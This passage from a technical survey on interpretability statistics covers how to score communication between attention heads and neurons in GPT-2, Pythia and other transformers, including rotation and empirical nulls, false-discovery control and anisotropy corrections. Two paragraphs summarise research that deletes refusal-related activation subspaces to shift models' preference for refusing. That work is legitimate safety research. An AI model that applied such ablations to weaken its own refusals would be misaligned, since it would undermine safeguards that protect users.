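where W_O belongs to the writer and W_K to the reader. Putting this into the least-squares formula gives

B_LS = W_Oᵀ W_K + (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ S W_K

The first term is the direct connection, which you can compute from the weights. The second comes from everything else in the stream that varies with the writer's output, such as the token's embedding or a component that relayed the writer's signal. More data gives a more precise estimate of the second term but does not shrink it. A strong regression with a small first term therefore points to a common cause or a relay rather than a direct channel.

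The two terms can also cancel. If a component between the writer and the reader reads the writer's output and writes its negative, the regression shows no relationship, but the weights still show a channel. Both results are correct, since the channel exists but the reader receives no net signal through it.

For direct connections in a transformer, the map from sender to receiver is known from the weights, so regression isn't needed to estimate it. Replacing B_LS in the three-step procedure with W_Oᵀ W_K, and keeping the recorded activations, gives the patterns that carry most of the direct signal on that text. Regression is still useful for measuring the total association between two components, including signals relayed through other components. Removing the token's identity and position from both sides first, as Celotto and colleagues do, makes that association easier to interpret. This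 is conservative because it also discards real communication when the sender passes on exactly that information. For example, the output of a first-layer head that attends only to its own position depends only on the token and its position, so a complete adjustment would remove all of it.

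## Setting the chance level when thousands of pairs are scored

To interpret a composition score, you need to know what unrelated components would score and how many channels were tested. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads with three routes each, which gives 28,512 candidate channels. Even if none of them were real, about 650 would score more than two standard deviations above the average by chance.

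### The rotation null

The simplest reference comes from turning one component's subspace at random within the residual stream while keeping its gains fixed. The scores over all such turns form the rotation null. Wang proves that C² has a mean of exactly 1/d under this null, whatever the gains. The weighted-cosine formula gives a short derivation:

1. C² is a weighted average of squared cosines, Σ p_k q_l cos²θ_kl.
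2. After a random turn, each of the writer's directions is equally likely to point anywhere.
3. The squared cosines between such a direction and the d axes of any orthonormal basis add up to 1. By symmetry they all have the same average, which must be 1/d. The reader's direction can serve as one of those axes, so every cos²θ_kl averages 1/d.
4. A weighted average of terms with mean 1/d also has mean 1/d, so E[C²] = 1/d.

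In GPT-2 small, the projection kernel (PK) of two heads adds up 64 × 64 such squared cosines, so its average is 64²/768 = 5.33. Yamagiwa and colleagues explain this number with colored balls. If you put a red ball in each of 64 boxes chosen at random from 768, then a blue ball in each of 64 boxes chosen at random from the same 768, an average of 5.33 boxes will contain both colors.

### How far chance scores scatter

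The gains don't affect the mean, but they do affect the spread. Wang's variance formula, rewritten in terms of the gain shares p_k and q_l, is

Var[C²] = 2 / ((d − 1)(d + 2)) · (Σp_k² − 1/d) · (Σq_l² − 1/d)

Σp_k² is 1 if the reader has all its gain in one direction, and 1/64 if it spreads the gain evenly over 64. A component with equal gain in all d directions makes the variance zero, because turning it changes nothing. The standardized score is then

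z = (C² − 1/d) / √Var[C²]

The table gives the spread for three kinds of pair in a 768-dimensional stream. The last column is the lowest z a pair can get, which happens when the reader takes nothing from the writer's directions.

| Pair | Standard deviation of C² | As a share of the mean | Lowest possible z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons | 0.0018 | 141% | −0.7 |
| A neuron and a head with 64 equal gains | 0.00022 | 17% | −5.9 |
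| Two heads with 64 equal gains each | 0.000026 | 2% | −49 |

PK corresponds to the last row. For random subspaces of dimension m, Yamagiwa and colleagues approximate its distribution as normal, with mean m²/d and variance 2m²(d − m)² / (d²(d − 1)(d + 2)). In GPT-2 small, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.108. The two variance formulas agree when all gains are equal.

Chance scores for heads vary so little that a tiny excess counts as significant. Two heads with equal gains reach z = 2 when C² is only 4% above chance. For heads 4.7 and 8.10, Wang sampled 4,000 random rotations, and the scores were close to normally distributed. The trained pair has z = 15.7, while a perfectly orthogonal pair with the same gains would have z = −36, so the trained pair's C² is only about 1.4 times the chance value.

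By the same arithmetic, the small rise in PK from a single shared direction is nearly eight standard deviations, which random rotation would almost never produce. Such a narrow channel is hard to detect because PK varies much more among trained pairs than under random rotation.

### Neuron pairs

For two neurons, C is a single absolute cosine. Under the null, the squared cosine follows a Beta(1/2, (d − 1)/2) distribution, and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.036 in GPT-2 small. Wang compared this distribution with the cosines of all 622,854,144 pairs of a neuron and a later-layer neuron in that model.

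| Absolute cosine above | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 |
| 0.23 | 0.07 | 78,861 |
| 0.30 | 0.00000001 | 26,100 |
| 0.50 | 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 2,066 |

The largest observed cosine is 0.89, whereas the largest from as many independent random draws would typically be about 0.22. Activations in the 2,066 pairs at 0.5 or above correlate far more strongly than those in random pairs, so the alignment is evidently not just a quirk of the weights.

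Every model in the survey has pairs like these, from 376 in GPT-Neo-125M to 6,001 in GPT-2 large. The counts are not strictly comparable, because a cosine of 0.5 is 14 standard deviations of the chance distribution in GPT-2 small but 32 in Pythia-6.9B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions.

The rotation null works well here because almost all neuron pairs follow it. Fewer than 0.1% of observed pairs have a cosine as high as 0.15, so a pair far in the tail is rare among trained neurons as well as under random rotation. The test can't detect pairs that are less aligned than chance, because z for two neurons can't go below −0.7.

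### Head pairs in seven trained models

The results for head pairs are very different. Wang computed z for every eligible pair of heads in seven models. The table gives the share of pairs at least two standard deviations above chance, then the share at least two below. Under random rotation, each share would be 2–3%.

| Model | K-composition | Q-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
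| GPT-2 medium | 54% / 28% | 62% / 20% | 25% / 58% |
| GPT-2 large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40% / 39% | 48% / 33% | 24% / 57% |
| Pythia-160m | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

Averaged over the three routes, 70% to 89% of a model's head pairs lie outside the two-standard-deviation band. In GPT-2 small, the K-composition pairs above chance have a median z of 16, and those below have a median of −8. For V-composition, at least half the pairs in every model are below chance, so later heads tend not to take their values from the directions earlier heads write to. Wang does not determine why.

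The pattern also depends on depth. In GPT-2 small, heads in layers 2–6 mostly couple above chance with heads one to three layers later, while heads in layers 7–11 mostly couple below chance with one another. Heads in layer 0 couple below chance with heads in layers 1–7 but strongly with heads in layers 10 and 11.

Randomly initialized weights have no preferred directions, so they should match the rotation null. They do in an untrained network of GPT-2 small's shape, where 2% of pairs are above chance and 2% are below for every route. Wang also followed two Pythia models through their public training checkpoints. In Pythia-160m, 61% of K-composition pairs and 73% of Q-composition pairs were above chance by step 1,000, and none were below. The share of K-composition pairs below chance reached 17% at step 4,000 and 27% by the end of training.

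Wang concludes that coupling comes first and avoidance appears only after step 1,000. This holds for queries and keys, but 7% of V-composition pairs in Pythia-160m were already below chance at step 1,000. In Pythia-2.8B, 56% of V-composition pairs were above chance at step 1,000 and none were below. By the end of training, 27% were above and 50% were below. The public step-0 and step-16,000 checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B contain the fully trained weights, so it is worth checking the files before repeating the comparison.

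### Why significance does not pick out channels

In GPT-2 small, an average of 47% of head pairs per route have z of 2 or more, so selecting channels with this threshold would connect nearly half of all candidates. A stricter correction for the number of tests would remove some borderline pairs, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because in most of these pairs the two heads really are oriented differently from a random pair.

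That orientation need not involve communication. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how far the PK values in GPT-2 small depart from the random-subspace distribution for all 16 ways of pairing the four weight types. The largest departure was for queries paired with queries. Both matrices in such a pair only read from the stream, so they cannot communicate. The pairing closest to random was one head's value weights with another head's output weights, but its spread still visibly differed from the theoretical one. They therefore warn against treating their normal distribution as the null in a significance test.

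Rejecting the rotation null shows that training has shaped how two components are oriented relative to each other. Training could have built a channel between them or pushed many components into the same few directions.

### Building an empirical null

It is more useful to identify pairs that stand out from other trained pairs of the same kind. Wang does this in four steps, estimating the null distribution from the scores themselves.

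1. Divide the candidates into strata by connection type and by the number of layers between writer and reader. Head pairs in GPT-2 small form 33 strata, 11 distances for each of the three routes. The largest have 1,584 pairs, one layer apart, and the smallest 144 pairs, eleven layers apart.

2. Find each stratum's median score and its median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from that median. Then compute z_e = (C − median) / (1.4826 · MAD). The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal the standard deviation if the scores are normally distributed.

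3. Convert each z_e into a p-value, the probability that a normal variable would exceed it.

4. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to each connection type. Sort its m p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest k for which the k-th one is at most 0.05·k/m, and select the first k pairs. This aims to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected pairs that really belong to the null, at or below 5%.

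With m = 9,504, selecting 350 pairs requires the 350th p-value to be at most 0.0018, which corresponds to a z_e of about 2.9. Wang's thresholds for GPT-2 small range from 2.8 to 3.2. Across the three routes, the procedure keeps 1,051 of the 28,512 candidates (3.7%), and these link 717 pairs of heads. Wang grouped the linked heads into communities and tested one community by ablation.

The median and MAD matter because a strong channel inflates the ordinary standard deviation and so lowers its own z-score. Suppose nine pairs score 0.030, 0.032, 0.033, 0.035, 0.036, 0.037, 0.039, 0.041 and 0.120. The median is 0.036 and the MAD is 0.003, so the last pair gets a z_e of about 19. With the mean and standard deviation, it gets only 2.6. In GPT-2 small, switching to the mean and standard deviation inflated the estimated spread by up to five times and removed 61% of the edges. Replacing the MAD with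 another robust measure, based on the interquartile range, made little difference, selecting 987 edges, all but one of which were among the original 1,051.

### What an empirical null assumes

Statisticians developed the empirical null for studies that test thousands of genes at once. In *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, Efron (2008) treats the cases as a mixture of a large null group and a small group of real effects. The method needs most scores near the center to come from the null group, and Efron assumes at least 90% of cases are null.

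The choice of null can determine the result. In a comparison of two inherited types of breast cancer, there were 107 significant genes under the theoretical null and none under the empirical null. In an HIV study, switching from the theoretical to the empirical null raised the count from 22 to 180.

Roquain and Verzelen (2019), in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, worked out when the approach can succeed if the null is normal but its center and spread are unknown. More than half the cases must be null, or the data can't identify the null distribution. The approach can match the error control and power of a procedure that uses the true null only if the number of real effects is small compared with n/log n, where n is the number of tests. They consider the usual practice questionable once about 10% of cases are real effects. For 9,504 pairs, n/log n is roughly 1,040,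 or 11% of the pairs, although the theorem describes how the limit grows with n and doesn't give an exact cut-off. If at least a quarter of the head pairs that score above random rotation are real channels, GPT-2 small is at or beyond that limit.

The procedure also assumes that the null scores are normally distributed, which *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) lists as one of the approach's difficulties. Composition scores can't be negative, so their distribution may well have a longer right tail, which would let ordinary pairs pass as channels.

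The opposite tail gives a rough check on the number of false edges. Roquain and Verzelen describe methods that assume only a symmetric null and estimate the false discoveries in one tail from the extreme scores in the other. Wang reports that 28 pairs in GPT-2 small fall as far below their stratum's median as the selected pairs are above it. If the null is symmetric, roughly 28 of the 1,051 edges are false, or 2.7%. The same calculation gives 4.5% for Pythia-2.8B and 3.6% for Pythia-6.9B. All three estimates are below the 5% target, but the true rates would be higher if the null were skewed to the right.

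Small strata also make the estimate of the spread less accurate. With 144 independent scores, the MAD estimates the spread to within about 10%. A threshold set at three standard deviations could then actually be at 2.7 or 3.3, and 0.35% or 0.05% of null pairs would pass. *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* warns that a seemingly negligible error in the null can greatly change the results.

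The scores in a stratum are not independent either, because each head appears in many pairs. Efron simulated 3,000 correlated cases, 300 of them real effects, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 10% target and the theoretical null. The share of discoveries that were false averaged 9%, but it was 3% in the simulations where the scores were most tightly bunched and 29% where they were most spread out. Estimating the null from the data counteracts this but makes the standard errors two to three times as large. Wang's 5% is therefore better read as a target, since the false share in any particular map may be higher or lower.

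As a practical safeguard, Roquain and Verzelen compute a range of plausible nulls and check which edges are selected under all of them. Edges that are no longer selected when the null's center or spread shifts slightly need other evidence.

### What it can hide

An empirical null treats the coupling that most pairs share as background. If every pair in a stratum used a real channel of about the same strength, the median would equal that strength and the procedure would select nothing. A pair's absence from the map is therefore not evidence that its two heads don't communicate. In Pythia-6.9B, 84% of K-composition pairs score above random rotation, so a typical pair that the procedure leaves out is still coupled well above chance.

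Many weak effects can also widen the null. Efron gives an example in which 90% of the true effects scatter slightly around zero and 10% lie far from it. The fitted null has a standard deviation of 1.14 instead of 1 because the fit includes the small effects in the null. Efron counts this as an advantage, since a geneticist wants to find the few genes worth studying, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to list every route between components.

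Stratifying by distance has a similar drawback. Each distance has its own median and spread, so the selected edges show how often a pair stands out at its own distance, not at which distance coupling is strongest. In GPT-2 small, heads in layers 2–6 mostly couple above chance with the next few layers, which raises the threshold for those pairs. The share of linked pairs rises from 6% at one layer apart to 14% at ten. Wang takes this as a sign that communication is long-range, but the higher threshold at short distances could also contribute to the rise.

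V-composition has the opposite problem. The typical pair scores below chance, so a pair could stand out from its stratum while barely exceeding random rotation. Reporting both z-scores for each edge reveals these pairs, as well as those that are strongly coupled but ordinary for their stratum.

Wang doesn't use the empirical null for connections with the embedding, position and unembedding matrices. Nearly every head reads the embedding, so there is no large null group to estimate from. In GPT-2 small's last layer, the share of neurons that read the embedding above chance exceeds the share that read it below chance by 88 percentage points. For these connections, Wang reports how far each score is from the scores under random rotation and doesn't select edges.

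## Telling a real channel from directions that every component shares

Anisotropy, the concentration of activations or weights in a few directions, can make two components overlap even if they exchange no information. The empirical null corrects for this only on average, because it is the same for every pair of heads.

### What one shared direction does to the scores

Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small share exactly one direction, and each head's other 63 directions are random within the remaining 767 dimensions. Their expected projection kernel (PK) is 1 + 63²/767, or 6.17, about 7.8 standard deviations above chance. If all 144 heads had this direction in all four of their weight matrices, each of the model's 28,512 candidate channels would typically look this significant.

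The effect on the composition score depends on gain. If the shared direction holds a share s of the squared gain on each side, and the other directions split the rest equally, then on average

C² = s² + (1 − s)²/767

| Share of squared gain on the common direction | C² | C² divided by chance | PK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 (all gains equal) | 0.0015 | 1.2 | 6.17 |
| 5% | 0.0037 | 2.8 | 6.17 |
| 20% | 0.041 | 31 | 6.17 |
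| 50% | 0.25 | 192 | 6.17 |

At 20%, C² is about 440 standard deviations above chance, although the two heads have nothing else in common. PK is much less sensitive to a single strong direction, because one direction can add at most 1 to it. PK is still misleading if components share many directions.

### Anisotropy in activations

Researchers usually measure anisotropy by the average cosine between the activations of randomly paired tokens. If every activation is first scaled to length 1, this average equals the squared length of their mean, so an average cosine of 0.85 implies a mean of length 0.92. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) adds a second measure, the length of the mean activation divided by the average length of the activations. Both measures detect an offset that all tokens share, but not a direction along which tokens vary greatly around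 zero.

The early measurements were made on models from 2018 and 2019. Ethayarajh reported in 2019 that any two words have almost parallel vectors in GPT-2's last layer. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced this to a few coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they averaged each term over 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia. For comparison, they used Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector.

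| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 8% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 30% |

Rogue dimensions are coordinates with much larger values than the rest. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Rogue dimensions also largely determine which tokens have similar vectors. After the three largest coordinates were removed from GPT-2's last layer, the cosine similarities between tokens explained only 23% of the variation in the original similarities.

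Training can make single coordinates stand out because layer normalization and the usual optimizers scale each coordinate separately. This can happen even though rotating the stream and all its matrices together leaves the model's behavior unchanged. For measuring communication, a rogue dimension is a shared direction that lies along an axis.

Newer models are also anisotropic, to varying degrees. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity above 0.85 at mid-depth in every model across five families, although XGLM-4.5B dips to 0.57 in part of the middle of the network. These include Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, released in 2025.

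Not every model has a few directions that dominate its variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model were 30–40. In the models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two principal components accounted for 50–90% of the variance in those layers, while the other models needed hundreds of components. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the embedding matrices of six recent large models and found that GPT-OSS-120B's was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next highest. Anisotropy therefore needs to be measured in the model being studied, using both the average cosine and the spread of variance.

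A common offset pushes all cosines toward 1 but can leave their order informative. In *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025) used cosines between the activations of a strongly anisotropic speech model to search 1,000 recordings for spoken words. Each word occurred in ten recordings. In the model's best layer, 55% of the ten closest matches contained the word, compared with 17% for standard acoustic features. A ranking of head pairs may likewise be informative even when anisotropy makes any fixed threshold useless.

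### Where it comes from

Rare tokens can't be the whole explanation for the common drift in token vectors. The proposed mechanism is that the training loss keeps pushing the vectors of rare tokens in the same direction, which makes all the vectors drift together. But in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found that models that read characters or bytes, and so have hardly any rare tokens, were also anisotropic, some more so than models with ordinary tokens. Most speech and vision transformers were anisotropic too, whereas most convolutional networks, an older type of image model, were not.

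Attention itself seems to contribute to these shared directions. Godey and colleagues passed random embeddings through an untrained transformer block and added the same vector to all of them. The outputs were slightly more alike than the inputs, and as the added vector grew, attention concentrated on fewer positions. When they followed a BERT model through training, the average query and key in many heads drifted along the same line, in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones. Attention became sharper over the same period.

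They suggest that training favors sharp attention and that the drift helps produce it by enlarging the dot products. A large common query can sharpen attention because it multiplies the differences between keys. The part of a key that is the same at every position has no such effect, because softmax cancels it, just as it cancels a key bias. If they are right, the shared direction has a function even though it carries little information of its own.

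### Overlap between matrices that only read

Weights also have preferred directions. Xiao, Sui and Ruan (2026), in *Flag Varieties*, measured the overlap between the query subspaces of heads in the same layer. These heads can't communicate with each other, so the overlap reflects only shared geometry. It averaged 0.188 in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.083 by chance, and 0.100 in Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 0.031 by chance. The overlap was more than two standard deviations above chance in every layer of both models, and it matched chance exactly in an untrained GPT-2 small. This fits Yamagiwa and colleagues' finding that pairs of query subspaces differ most from random subspaces.

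An average overlap can't distinguish a few identical heads from many that partly overlap, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge of their measure. In a GPT-2 layer with twelve heads, the average would be 0.188 if all the heads had about eight directions in common and were otherwise random. It would be 0.167 if four heads were identical and the rest random, and 0.222 if five were identical. The eigenvalues of the summed projection matrices would help tell these cases apart. A direction that all twelve heads contain has an eigenvalue of 12, while one that only four contain has an eigenvalue of at least 4 but well below 12 if the other heads are random.

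Weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at every training step, may explain part of the overlap. Xiao and colleagues show that if the sum of two heads' query matrices is fixed, the total squared weight is smallest when the heads are identical. This is a toy argument, since nothing in a real model fixes that sum. Their result for a linear reader with fixed inputs seems more relevant. Weight decay at rate λ multiplies the part of the reader outside the span of its inputs by e^(−λt) over time t. Readers would therefore come to resemble one another wherever activations occupy few dimensions, even if they use different information.

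### Centering and removing shared directions

The corrections are easiest to compare on one case, the two heads that share a single direction with 20% of the squared gain on each side. If activations have 100 times as much variance along that direction as along each of the other 767, it carries about 12% of the total variance.

Centering means subtracting the mean activation from every activation, which CKA and regression already do. In weight-based measures, the equivalent is to project the mean's direction out of every reading and writing matrix. According to Godey and colleagues, Biś and colleagues found in 2021 that subtracting the mean leaves language models' representations almost evenly spread. Removing the mean loses little if the goal is to measure what information passes, because a constant carries no information. The constant can still affect behavior, since it acts as a bias on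 the component that reads it.

Centering does not change variance. A coordinate with mean zero and standard deviation 30, among 767 others with standard deviation 1, still accounts for 54% of the total variance, so Timkey and van Schijndel also divided each coordinate by its standard deviation. Cosines then agreed better with human judgments of word similarity, and the apparent decline in quality in the last layers disappeared. But this standardization depends on the coordinate axes, so it would miss a dominant direction that lies between them.

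A more general method removes the strongest shared directions, whichever way they point. Mu and Viswanath proposed it for word vectors in 2018, subtracting the mean and then the top few principal components. A version for weights has three steps:

1. Divide every reading matrix R and writing matrix W by its Frobenius norm, so that no component dominates.
2. Add up all the matrices RᵀR and WWᵀ, and put the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in the columns of a matrix V.
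3. Replace R with R(I − VVᵀ) and W with (I − VVᵀ)W, then recompute the scores. Chance for C² is now 1/(d − k).

If V contains the shared direction, removing V lowers the example's C² from 0.041 to 1/767, which is exactly chance. But the choice of k is arbitrary, and anything that passes through V disappears from the results. Removing V also raises the scores of the remaining alignments, because it shrinks the norms in the denominator. It makes sense to report scores for several values of k alongside the uncorrected ones.

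Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of removal to activations in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*. They studied five categories of request that models refuse, such as copyright violations and phishing. For each request, they took the difference between the activations under a prompt that encourages refusal and those under a prompt that encourages compliance. The main components of these differences defined a subspace for each category. The raw subspaces overlapped heavily for nearly all pairs of categories. After the researchers removed the two components that correlated best with the model's preference for refusing over complying, the overlaps ranged from low to high, so much of the original similarity had come from a shared decision signal.

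The average corrected overlap was still 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, 0.33 in Mistral-7B and 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.0005 for random planes. But the random planes were sampled uniformly from the whole residual stream, and in anisotropic activations even unrelated categories would overlap more than those planes do.

### Whitening

Whitening rescales the stream so that activations have equal variance in every direction. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, whitening replaces x with Σ^(−½)x, W with Σ^(−½)W and R with RΣ^½. The product RW stays the same, so only the norms in the denominator of C change.

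In the example, whitening raises the reader's share on the common direction from 20% to 96% but lowers the writer's share to 0.25%. C² drops from 0.041 to about 0.0024, slightly less than twice chance, because a writer's output now counts for little along a direction where the stream already varies a great deal. Whitening doesn't help PK, because the common direction is a principal component of the activations here. Whitening therefore changes its length but not its orientation, and the two subspaces still share it.

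Whitening magnifies whatever a writer puts into directions where activations hardly vary, and much of that may be noise. Adding a small constant to all the variances limits this, but the size of the constant is another arbitrary choice. Estimating Σ also takes many more tokens than the stream has dimensions, and the result will differ between ordinary prose and code. For activation measures, whitening both sides makes CKA depend only on the canonical correlations.

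### Random subspaces that match the data

Another option is to keep the score and change the baseline. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) did this in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, using recordings of 127 and 98 neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys saw a target, waited, and reached for it after a signal. The researchers wanted to know whether preparing a movement and making it use the same patterns of neural activity.

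The researchers found the top ten principal components of the activity in each period. Their alignment index divides the preparatory variance that the movement components capture by the amount that the preparatory components capture. It is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and 0 if they don't overlap. The index was close to 0 in both monkeys.

Two sets of ten random directions among a hundred neurons would also give a low index, so a low value alone proves little. Elsayed and colleagues therefore drew random directions according to the covariance of the full data, which makes directions with more activity more likely. One way to draw a k-dimensional subspace like this is to multiply a d × k matrix of independent normal numbers by Σ^½ and take an orthonormal basis of the columns. The measured index was lower than this matched baseline, so the preparation and movement subspaces overlap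 less than random draws from the same activity would.

Matching has the opposite effect on the example. A random 64-dimensional subspace drawn from an even spread contains about 8% of the shared direction's squared length, while a covariance-matched one contains about 90%. The expected PK for unrelated heads rises from 5.33 to 6.00, and the pair's excess shrinks from 7.8 standard deviations to about 1.6. This is correct if the direction is only background. But if the pair does communicate through it, the matched baseline hides the channel, because unrelated components drawn this way are also likely to use that direction.

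The monkey recordings also show that activity can pass between subspaces that overlap little. A simple linear map accounted for how activity moved from the preparatory subspace into the movement subspace. An MLP in a transformer can do something similar by reading from one subspace and writing to another.

### Comparing a pair with its partners

A shared direction adds approximately the writer's share of gain on it times the reader's share to C². If those shares vary between heads, a pair can score high merely because both members use the common direction heavily. You can estimate this part of the score from the other pairs each head belongs to:

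expected excess = (writer's average excess over its other readers) × (reader's average excess over its other writers) / (average excess over all pairs)

Here the excess is C² minus 1/d. A pair's expected excess is the writer's average excess times the reader's average excess, divided by the overall average. The actual excess minus the expected excess measures what is specific to the pair. Suppose two writers have shares of 0.1 and 0.3 in a common direction, and two readers have the same shares. If there is no other signal, the four pairs' excesses are the products 0.01, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.09, and simple averages over both partners are enough. For the last pair, the formula gives 0.06 × 0.06 / 0.04 = 0.09, which matches the actual excess. Adding the two averages and subtracting the overall one gives 0.08, which leaves an error of 0.01.

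This correction needs no activations and no choice of k. It suits hubs such as head 4.7 in GPT-2 small, which has high PK with many partners. It works poorly for V-composition, where the typical pair scores below chance and the averages can be near zero or negative. It also removes most of the score of a writer that really feeds nearly every later head. Using medians helps preserve the scores of writers with few real targets. For example, the previous-token head 4.11 can write to 84 later heads, so a handful of induction heads among them would barely change its median.

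### Weighting overlap by the data

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* combines a data-dependent score with a matching baseline. Its similarity measure compares how two heads read from or write to the stream:

1. Subtract the mean from the activations and find their principal components.
2. Multiply each head's OV matrix by these directions, each scaled by its singular value. Call the result A.
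3. Compute AᵀA to describe what the head reads, and AAᵀ to describe what it writes.
4. Divide the sum of the entrywise products of two heads' matrices by the product of their Frobenius norms.

The score is 0 if the heads use perpendicular directions of the data and 1 if the matrices are proportional. Without data weighting, random matrices score about d_head/(d + d_head + 1). For the 67-million-parameter model in the paper, with 128-dimensional heads and a 768-dimensional stream, the formula gives 0.143, the same as the average of 1,000 simulated pairs.

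The researchers had no formula for the baseline with data weighting, so they simulated it by multiplying random matrices by the same scaled directions. The derivation still holds approximately if d is replaced by the data's participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions from the discussion of CKA. In the example, that ratio is about 70, which would raise the baseline for unrelated heads of this size from 0.143 to about 0.64. A weighted similarity of 0.6 would therefore be unremarkable.

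Five of the six heads in the model's second layer help attend to the previous token, but their similarities barely differed from the weighted baseline. The researchers suggest that several heads together may read more about the previous token than one head could. For heads that attend to punctuation and other syntactic boundaries, they computed the weighting only from tokens where the relevant key weights mattered. The reading subspaces were again not very similar, while the writing subspaces were somewhat more similar than random.

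The drawback is that high-variance directions dominate the score. A narrow channel along a low-variance direction would hardly affect it, and a rogue dimension could account for most of both the score and the baseline.

### High alignment in networks that learned different things

A score can be far above every baseline and still fail to distinguish the networks you want to tell apart. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, the mean cosine between what attention writes and what the MLP reads was 0.923 in networks that learned modular arithmetic properly, compared with 0.248 for random subspaces. Seven networks that only memorized their training data had values from 0.839 to 0.947, so the alignment can't be credited to the general solution.

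The model's layout explains this alignment better than anisotropy does. The network has one layer and gives its answer at the position of the equals sign, which is the same token in every problem, so the only part of the MLP's input that varies there comes from attention. Any network that fits its training data has to use this channel, whether it memorizes or generalizes. The alignment therefore probably reflects a real channel, but we can't infer from it what the channel carries.

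The other alignments fit this interpretation. The MLP's writing directions closely matched the unembedding's reading directions, with a mean cosine of 0.885. The MLP's reading and writing directions had a mean cosine of only 0.330, even though the MLP passes information from one to the other. So a useful control for a claim about function is a network with the same architecture but without the function.

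### When the shared direction is the channel

All these corrections could remove the signal that the analysis is meant to find, because they treat whatever components have in common as background. A direction that every component uses could be a broadcast channel, where one or more components write a signal that many read.

Wang gives the clearest evidence that this happens. Pooling the coupling coefficients of all heads in a model yielded a two-dimensional subspace, and deleting it reduced the model's ability to continue repeated sequences by 82–96% across six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The subspace was distinct from the largest principal components of the activations and from the outlier dimensions. Centering the activations or removing the outlier dimensions would therefore not necessarily affect it, but removing the directions that most heads' weights share could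 easily delete it.

The refusal experiments support the same conclusion. Sharma and colleagues deleted one category's subspace from the activations and measured the change in the model's preference for refusing requests in another category. The effects were 147 to 319 times as large as those of deleting random planes, but the corrected overlap predicted their size poorly. Some pairs with low overlap had stronger effects than some with high overlap. In the larger models, the correlation between overlap and effect size was about 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 for Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern. Strong effects occurred mainly when the overlap was high and the deleted subspace also lay close to the decision directions.

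The experiment's design explains part of the poor prediction. The researchers computed overlap after removing the decision directions, but they deleted the original subspaces, which still contained those directions. The corrected overlap therefore could not reflect any effect that ran through the decision directions. The correction revealed differences between the categories, but it discarded directions that strongly affected what the model did.

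A large shared direction does not necessarily affect a model's predictions in proportion to its size. Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the predictions changed. The coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity did not have a correspondingly large effect on the predictions. Neither a direction's size nor the number of components that share it is enough to show whether it is a real channel.

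### Observations that separate the cases

The easiest check is whether the signal varies, which can be done by projecting the stream onto the shared direction v and comparing the variance of v·x with its squared mean. If v·x is almost constant, the direction can serve as a bias but carries little information about the input. For keys, the relevant variation is between positions in the same text, because a signal that is equal at all positions in a text cancels in the softmax, even if it differs between texts.

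If the signal does vary, find out who supplies it. The stream is a sum of its writers' outputs, so its variance along v splits exactly between them. A writer with output w supplies the share

Cov(v·w, v·x) / Var(v·x)

These shares add up to 1 over all the writers, including the embedding, though a writer that cancels others has a negative share. Suppose a pair scores high because of v, but its writer supplies only 0.5% of the variance there. We then learn little about that pair from the high score, since almost everything the reader receives along v comes from elsewhere. If the writer supplies 60%, the reader receives a substantial signal from it, even if eighty other heads receive the same signal. Like any split by writer, this one counts what a relay passes on as the relay's own contribution.

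Another check is to compute C for pairs that cannot communicate in a single forward pass, such as a late writer and an early reader, or two heads in the same layer. If these pairs score as high as pairs that can communicate, the score mostly reflects common geometry. This doesn't rule out a broadcast, because late heads may also write to the shared direction. If scores are higher only for pairs that can communicate, the difference is harder to explain by anisotropy alone, provided the comparison accounts for layer.

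Recomputing the pair's score without v then separates private alignment from common alignment.

| Score without v | Signal along v | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still well above other pairs | Any | The pair has alignment of its own |
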